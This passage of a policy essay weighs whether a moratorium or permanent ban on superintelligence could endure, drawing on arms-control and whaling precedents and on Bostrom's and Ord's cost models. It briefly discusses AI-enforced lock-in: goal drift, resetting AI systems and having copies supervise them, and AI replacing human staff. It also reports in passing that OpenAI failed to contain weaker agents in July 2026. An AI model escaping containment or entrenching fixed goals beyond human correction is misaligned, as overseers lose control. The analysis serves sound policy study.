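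Arms control between great powers has an even less encouraging record. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in a 1972 treaty, which ended after thirty years when President Bush withdrew to build the defences it prohibited. Their treaty on intermediate-range missiles lasted 31 years, until the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Both treaties had the same test for withdrawal as MIRI's draft. An AI treaty could likewise end because the forbidden technology had become more attractive or because one side no longer trusted the other.

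Leaving out the withdrawal clause would not necessarily make a moratorium last longer. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause. The UN's lawyers replied that it could not leave unless every other party agreed. North Korea is still formally bound by the covenant but violates it.

Governments can use a treaty's scheduled reviews to weaken it or to strengthen it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which a conference had to decide how long to extend it. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. How long a treaty lasts depends heavily on what happens if a review ends in disagreement, as the history of commercial whaling shows.

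### The whaling moratorium

In 1972 a UN conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling, but the International Whaling Commission, which sets catch limits for its member states, preferred to regulate each species and stock separately. By 1982, disputes over whale numbers had made those limits hard to agree on, and more members objected to whaling itself. The commission voted for a halt that year by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, narrowly exceeding the required three-quarters majority.

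The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 deep-sea season and the 1986 coastal season "and thereafter". The commission was to keep the rule under review using the best scientific advice, and by 1990 at the latest it would assess the effects on whale stocks and consider other limits. In *The 'moratorium'*, the commission calls the measure a "pause or 'moratorium'" and says the wording implied that better science might make other limits possible.

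The commission never set those other limits. In 1994 it accepted its scientists' new method for calculating safe catches, but it has never used the method to allow commercial whaling. At a 1992 meeting in Glasgow, 16 of 28 countries voted to set up a monitoring scheme that could lead to new quotas, and 11 abstained (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Only Norway voted against, because it wanted to end the moratorium immediately. Japan asked year after year for an interim quota of 50 minke whales for its coastal communities, and the commission kept refusing (International Whaling Commission, 2000).

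The halt has now lasted forty years, mainly because the words "and thereafter" in the text keep the limit at zero until members agree on another one, which takes a three-quarters majority. Countries opposed to whaling needed that majority to start the halt, but they need just over a quarter of the votes to keep it. The commission's "pause" is therefore a moratorium as this report uses the word. Opponents of an AI pause warn that a halt presented as temporary could become permanent, and this has more or less happened for the members still bound by the whaling rule.

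The moratorium on commercial whaling left the industry's rules in place. The International Whaling Commission's *1946 Whaling Convention Schedule* (2019) still contains detailed rules for factory ships, including one that usually bars a ship from processing most baleen whales elsewhere for a year after working in the far south. If members agreed on new catch limits, whalers could legally start again under the existing treaty. A moratorium on AI could likewise keep its licensing rules and inspectors in place in case governments chose to lift it.

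But the countries that most wanted to hunt whales found ways round the ban. Members may opt out of a new rule by objecting within a set time. Norway objected and has hunted commercially since 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992 and returned ten years later with a reservation that allowed it to resume. Japan accepted the ban but used an exemption for scientific research to keep killing whales. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify for the exemption. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling, though only in its own waters.

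Most whales have still benefited. In most recent years the three countries together have killed fewer than 1,000, compared with tens of thousands a year in the industry's busiest decades. Weak demand has helped, because most Japanese people no longer eat whale regularly. A whaling moratorium can do a lot of good even with three countries outside it, because each additional whale killed adds only a little harm. A single country outside a ban on superintelligence could defeat the ban's purpose.

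The whaling rule suggests that an AI treaty should make a halt hard to lift without making it easy to avoid. MIRI's draft gives members no right to opt out of individual rules, but the two members of its council could lift the halt as soon as they agreed to. A larger council might be less likely to lift it, but members who wanted it lifted would then have more reason to leave the treaty.

### Whether a permanent ban needs advanced AI

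Human institutions seldom last a thousand years with their aims unchanged. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine why governments have lost power or changed direction:

- Other countries intervene. Isolated Japan almost completely suppressed the use of guns, but rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.
- Leaders grow old and die, and their successors may want something different.
- New technology changes people's values, as agriculture probably did by favouring hierarchy.
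- Soldiers and officials rebel, or stand aside while others do.

They argue that AGI able to match any worker on both quality and cost could remove these causes. Their argument concerns institutions of every kind. One of their examples of a goal that such an institution might preserve is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, and a ban on superintelligence would be a similar goal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

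1. **Preserve the purpose.** The founders of an institution could store their intentions in an AI system that had learned how to apply them to difficult cases. Future officials could consult an unaltered copy instead of arguing about what an old text meant.
2. **Prevent copying errors.** Computers could keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy had an independent 1 per cent chance of an error in a given place, the majority of three copies would be wrong there about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent.
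3. **Prevent changes of mind.** An AI that kept learning might gradually change its goals. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state and have other copies supervise them.
4. **Replace unreliable staff.** If AI systems did all the essential work, including running the armed forces, no general or official could bring the institution down by refusing to cooperate.
5. **Prevent rivals.** An institution with overwhelming economic and military power, in effect a world government, could watch everyone closely enough to stop anyone else from becoming a threat.

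They conclude that such an institution could last for millions of years, because natural disasters large enough to destroy every copy are very rare. They claim that this is feasible, but not that it is likely or desirable. They are least sure about making AI systems share an institution's goals and keep them, since nobody yet knows how to do either reliably. They think this would be easier for a dominant institution, which would need only human-level systems and could forbid faster but less trustworthy ones.

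The institution could start out imperfect, with enough investment to last a few decades, and use that time to make itself more secure. Its hazard would fall in stages, much as in the table's regime where the hazard halves every decade. But the institution might fail before it became secure. If each year brought a 1 per cent chance of failure and a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming permanently secure, it would have only about a one in three chance of becoming secure before it failed.

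The argument suggests that a moratorium with a lower capability threshold would be harder to sustain for millennia. MIRI wants to stop before anyone builds an AGI, so its treaty would rule out the systems that could make the moratorium last that long. The treaty would have to depend on people, whose views change and who are eventually replaced. A ban that began only at superintelligence could use human-level AI as inspectors and guards. Finnveden and his colleagues think that AI well below human level in some respects, or the right mix of other technologies, might also be enough.

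*AGI and Lock-in* also considers an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting. That would suit a moratorium better than a permanent ban, since future generations could still lift the halt but nobody could secretly break it. However, the AI enforcing the moratorium would itself be a danger. If Aguirre is right that many expert-level systems working together would probably amount to superhuman AI, a government with enough human-level AI to police the whole world might be able to build superhuman AI just by giving those systems a different task.

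## What would be lost by never building it

A ban lasting thousands of years would spare people any harm from superintelligence but also deny them any benefits. Toby Ord and Nick Bostrom, two of the philosophers who have done most to publicise the risk of extinction, also supply the main arguments against a permanent ban. By their reasoning, a very long delay could be worthwhile, but a permanent halt would itself be a disaster.

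### Counting every future life

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support 10²³ people at once, with 10 billion around each of its 10¹³ stars. On that estimate, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the region.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose only about 1 per cent of it, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Someone who counts every future life equally should therefore accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

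A permanent ban would lose everything that depends on superintelligence. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom estimated that the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ more lives if a billion people lived here for another billion years. People who spread through the reachable universe could have at least 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² lives of a century each. If they could spread that far only with the help of superintelligence, someone who considered only the expected number of lives would prefer even a 99 per cent risk of extinction to a ban that never ended.

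Bostrom classifies "permanent stagnation" as an existential catastrophe, comparable in seriousness to extinction. In this outcome, humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature physically possible. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia. His examples of dystopia include a world that gives up all further technological progress and is eventually destroyed by a natural disaster it could have learned to prevent.

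A ban on superintelligence would be much narrower than that, since people could go on improving most other technology. If they could eventually settle other planets with ordinary engineering and weaker AI, the ban might only delay them, and delay matters little on this view. The argument against a permanent ban therefore depends on the claim that most of humanity's potential is out of reach without superintelligence, which nobody can yet check. It also assumes that something is lost when a possible person never exists. Many people do not think they wrong anybody by having fewer children, and they may distrust a calculation in which the interests of trillions of unborn people always outweigh those of the living.

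### What people now alive could gain

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves future generations out and asks when a launch would be best for people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, because everyone now alive is going to die anyway, at a rate of about 170,000 people a day. His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching:

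1. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. (Global life expectancy is roughly 73, and the median age is a little over 30.)
2. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400.
3. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, the average person can expect (1 − x) × 1,400 more years.
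4. This is more than 40 years whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The highest risk worth taking depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, that limit would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if it also made life twice as good.

An average also doesn't show how the years are distributed. A launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of people and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would raise the average from 40 years to 42, yet hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Bostrom does not claim that people should accept a 97 per cent risk. He notes that few would bet their lives on a coin toss that might double their remaining years, and his later models allow for such caution. They also allow for people who value later years less, and his formulas put the threshold at about 44 per cent if people value each year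 of life 3 per cent less than the year before.

### How waiting changes the answer

People could also build superintelligence later, when safety research has made it less dangerous. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the danger removed by another year's research no longer makes up for the people who would die during that year:

risk at the best launch date = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

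Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), m₁ is the yearly chance with it (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk of the launch. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is 0.105 and the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. A fall from 50 per cent to that level takes 9.4 years.

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
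|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

In this version of the model, never building is the best choice only when disaster is nearly certain and research does not help. It is the best choice more often if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. Without safety progress, they should then never build at any of the model's initial risks of 50 per cent or more. If the risk falls by 0.1 per cent a year, they should wait 142 years when it starts at 50 per cent and 825 years when it starts at 99 per cent.

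The model makes waiting look worse than it is by assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but most people now alive are young and will die later than the model assumes. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8 per cent of the population. At that rate, the best delay in the 50 per cent example would be about 20 years. The true best delay is probably between 9 and 20 years, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

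Counting future generations changes the answer much more. In Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the downside of waiting is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. The table shows both kinds of reasoning applied to a launch whose risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year.

| Whose lives count | Loss from a year's delay | Risk at the best launch date | Best delay |
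|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| People now alive, at today's death rate | 0.8% | 6% | 20 years |
| All generations, if other threats carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| All generations, if there are no other threats | One billionth | About 1 in 100 million | 170 years |

The last row assumes only that humanity has a billion years ahead of it and loses one for each year of delay. Even then the best delay is finite, because the risk eventually becomes too small to justify more delay. Research is unlikely to make the same progress every year for 170 years, and slower progress could justify a much longer wait. But if progress stopped altogether, waiting longer would not reduce the risk, and people would have to choose between accepting the remaining risk and imposing a permanent ban.

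Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built an AGI, because they could then study the real system and use it to help. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). If he is right, a ban with a threshold below AGI would rule out the most useful safety research. But his plan depends on developers containing the system while they study it, and OpenAI failed to contain much weaker agents in July 2026.

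### Do people care only about those now alive?

The online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was largely about whether the paper can leave future generations out of its analysis. One reader argued that if politicians were told everyone in the world would become infertile but otherwise live happily, they would surely call it a catastrophe, though it would shorten nobody's life. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Another criticism was that people now alive want their children and humanity to survive, so even a theory that counts only existing people should give those wishes some weight.

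Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, and that his paper worked out the implications of one view among several, which he does not consider right on its own. This limits what the paper can show about a ban, because the people a ban would affect hold a mixture of views. Someone who cares mostly about the living but somewhat about humanity's future would want to wait longer than the paper's tables suggest, though probably not forever.

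### Imposing the risk on strangers

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still needs the patient's permission, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be risking the lives of 8 billion people without their permission. Even the 1 per cent risk in Ord's example would mean about 80 million expected deaths.

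A 1 per cent risk of killing everyone alive amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, roughly as many as ordinary causes produce in fifteen months. Someone who counted only the deaths of existing people might therefore accept that risk to end ageing two years sooner. Those who find this monstrous usually believe that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. On that view, the builder would be responsible for the 80 million deaths in a way that nobody is responsible for deaths from old age. But a government that enforces a ban goes beyond failing to save people, because it stops others from developing something that might have saved them, so it also needs a justification that it can give to the dying.

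Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose and less time to wait. The interests of the young would count for more if extra years beyond about 70 were worth little, a view he calls the "full cup". He rejects this view, partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

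Nobody could get the consent of every person on Earth, and children could not give it. A rule that required unanimous consent to every risk would also prohibit aeroplanes, which occasionally kill people on the ground. Ord's more practical suggestion is that nobody should build superintelligence until at least half of the world's people favour it, but a majority would not obviously be entitled to risk everyone else's lives. Societies tolerate risks to bystanders mainly when the risks are small and the benefits are widely shared. The benefits of superintelligence could be widely shared, but at present nobody can show that the risks are small.

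Lack of consent is a good reason not to build superintelligence yet, but a weaker reason to ban it permanently, because later generations might consent. A ban designed to bind them would also impose a decision they had no say in.

### Whether people would still govern themselves

Some reasons for a ban would remain even if engineers made superintelligence perfectly safe. Suppose it pursued only what was good for people and could identify that better than any parliament. People could keep their elections, but overruling the machine would nearly always make them worse off, so they would gradually stop doing it. They might be healthy and rich but have little real influence over how their societies developed. Someone who values self-government for its own sake could reject that future however safe the technology was.

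The philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes, saw humanity's future as a shared "vast project" that includes the search for a more just society, science, the arts, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Bostrom argues that any existential catastrophe, including permanent stagnation, would end this project or drastically reduce its scope. But supporters of a ban can also use Adams's view to answer the claim that stagnation is comparable to extinction, because people could continue all of this without superintelligence, perhaps for a very long time. If a machine did the science and made the important political decisions, the project might continue but no longer be a human one.

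This is the best argument for "never", because no amount of safety research would answer it. Its weakness is that self-governing people may want to delegate, and a permanent ban would deny them that choice to protect their control over nearly everything else. Patients already follow medical advice they cannot check. A society might likewise choose to consult a superintelligence about disease while keeping it out of politics, though it is uncertain whether such a limit would hold.

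### How much weaker AI could provide

Aguirre claims that weaker systems can deliver nearly all of the benefits. If he is right, a permanent ban would mean losing much less. Readers can test the claim with Bostrom's calculation by replacing the 40 years that people have left today with the number they would have if weaker AI improved medicine.

| Average years left with weaker AI only | Highest risk worth taking for 1,400 years |
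|---|---|
| 40 | 97% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 700 | 50% |
| 1,300 | 7% |

Curing most cancers and heart disease would barely change the result, because people would still age and die. To change it much, weaker AI would have to slow ageing nearly as well as a superintelligence could, and nobody knows whether this is possible. The 1,400-year figure is just as speculative, though. If the most any technology could provide was 60 more years, and weaker AI could provide 55 of them, the highest risk worth taking would be about 8 per cent.

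Bostrom agrees that better medicine would reduce the number of lives lost by waiting. Suppose people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90 per cent within five years, without AGI. Most of them could then expect to be alive in fifty years, and a fifty-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay would now. An early breakthrough in ageing would therefore be one of the best developments for supporters of a long moratorium. Bostrom doubts that it will come soon, because new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most of the world.

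A ban would give up more benefits if it also covered systems well below superintelligence. For example, the compute limit in MIRI's draft treaty would rule out larger general-purpose models that might speed up medical research. A ban that began only at superintelligence would keep those possible benefits, but it would let developers get closer to building a dangerous system.

### Would it take a world government?

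In a 2023 essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that halting AI indefinitely would probably require something like a world government. As chips and training methods improve, more people become able to build the forbidden system, and a single country outside the agreement could end the halt. Whoever enforces the halt would therefore need power over every country, and more of it over time.

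Supporters can reply that states have banned chemical and biological weapons without a world government, and that a few countries control the supply of advanced chips. This is a good answer for the first decade or two, but it gets weaker as training a banned model takes fewer chips. Restrictions on research and chipmaking would slow that trend, but someone would have to enforce them too. Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger against a permanent ban than against a twenty-year moratorium.

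Bostrom writes that a pause could backfire, among other ways, by creating a strong control apparatus that moves the world towards totalitarianism. He thinks a pause is least likely to become permanent when the leading developer pauses only for as long as its lead lasts, because that pause ends once a competitor catches up. A ban that every country enforced would have no such natural end, since AI development could not continue anywhere. A looser agreement would avoid this, but the work might then move to secret programmes or to the least cooperative states.

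Nick Bostrom examined the case for surveillance in a 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". As *Nick Bostrom An Introduction* summarises the idea, innovation proceeds largely by trial and error, and the errors become more catastrophic as technology grows more powerful. Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Inventors have not yet drawn one that destroys civilisation by default, but they cannot put a ball back. If one invention let almost anybody kill millions, he argued, civilisation might survive only with much stronger global governance and policing that could stop people before they acted. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, monitored by computers and officials. He did not recommend introducing it, and he warned that a despot could misuse such powers.

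A ban on superintelligence would not need mass surveillance at first, since inspectors could watch large data centres rather than most people. If ordinary computers became powerful enough, inspectors would have to watch far more people or accept that someone might break the ban. Supporters can also argue that intrusive surveillance may be needed anyway to guard against engineered germs, in which case the ban would add little. Building superintelligence could also lead to more surveillance than banning it, because a government that controlled one could use it to watch everybody. The important question is how much more power the ban would give governments than they would otherwise have, which is hard to estimate.

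### Who would be allowed to build it?

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected to the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement because of its conditions for lifting the proposed prohibition on superintelligence. Scientists would have to do research before they could agree that superintelligence was safe, and he did not see how they could do it under a prohibition. He expected the result to be a global body with a monopoly on the technology and almost unchecked power. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed ever building superintelligence.

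His objection is therefore to a conditional prohibition, because a permanent ban would give no official body a licence to build what everyone else may not. MIRI's proposal is more vulnerable to this objection, since one of its suggested conditions for ending the halt is a single, globally monitored project to build the AI.

Ball's critics replied that governments routinely prohibit unsafe products without centralising power. Medicine regulators, for example, judge companies' evidence but do not make the drugs themselves. The comparison is limited because a company can test a drug on a few hundred volunteers, whereas a single test of a superintelligence might endanger everyone. Still, shared international control would give more governments a say than the unregulated race that Scher and colleagues fear.

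Even a permanent ban with no official builder would leave some power concentrated. The governments that ran the inspections would know where the world's chips were and could seize them. They would also be well placed to start a secret project of their own, so someone would still need to oversee the inspectors.

### Keeping the option open

When people are unsure, it usually makes sense to prefer a mistake they can correct, such as a ban that governments can later lift, over one they can't, such as extinction. Similarly, Bostrom wrote in 2013 that people may be confused about what is ultimately valuable, so they should preserve their ability to recognise it and to steer the future accordingly.

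How good this argument is depends on how likely a ban is to become irreversible. Suppose that launching now carries a risk p of extinction, and that a long halt would reduce it to s, but with a probability e that the halt would never end. Count a successful launch as worth 1, extinction as 0, and life under an endless halt as w. The halt is the better choice when:

e < (p − s) ÷ (1 − s − w)

| Risk now (p) | Risk after the halt (s) | Worth of an endless halt (w) | The halt is better if e is below |
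|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 2% | 0 | 18% |
| 20% | 2% | 0.5 | 38% |
| 50% | 5% | 0 | 47% |

Someone who counts all future lives equally and thinks superintelligence is essential to most of them would put w near 0. If the launch risk is 5 per cent, that person should reject a halt with even a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent. Someone who thinks human life without superintelligence is about as good would put w near 1, and then the chance of permanence hardly matters.

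A halt could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Bostrom compares the process to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, people might see an immediate danger and a distant benefit, and postpone the launch again. Even people with consistent preferences could do this. If the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, each new group would have as much reason to wait a few more decades as the last. Bostrom expects competition between countries to prevent this in most cases, but an international body with wide discretion would face less competition. The institutions that enforced the ban could also become entrenched, especially if they relied on AI systems whose aims never changed.

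The option-value argument therefore supports a moratorium or a conditional prohibition better than a permanent ban, which is meant to give up the option of building it later. Supporters of a permanent ban could answer that any procedure for lifting it would give companies something to lobby for, and that later generations could repeal the ban anyway. But a ban that was easy to repeal would offer little more protection than a moratorium, and making repeal harder would reduce the value of the option.

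Even a ban that governments could easily lift would have irreversible effects on some people. At the current rate, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year halt. If superintelligence could have saved them, lifting the ban afterwards would not help them.
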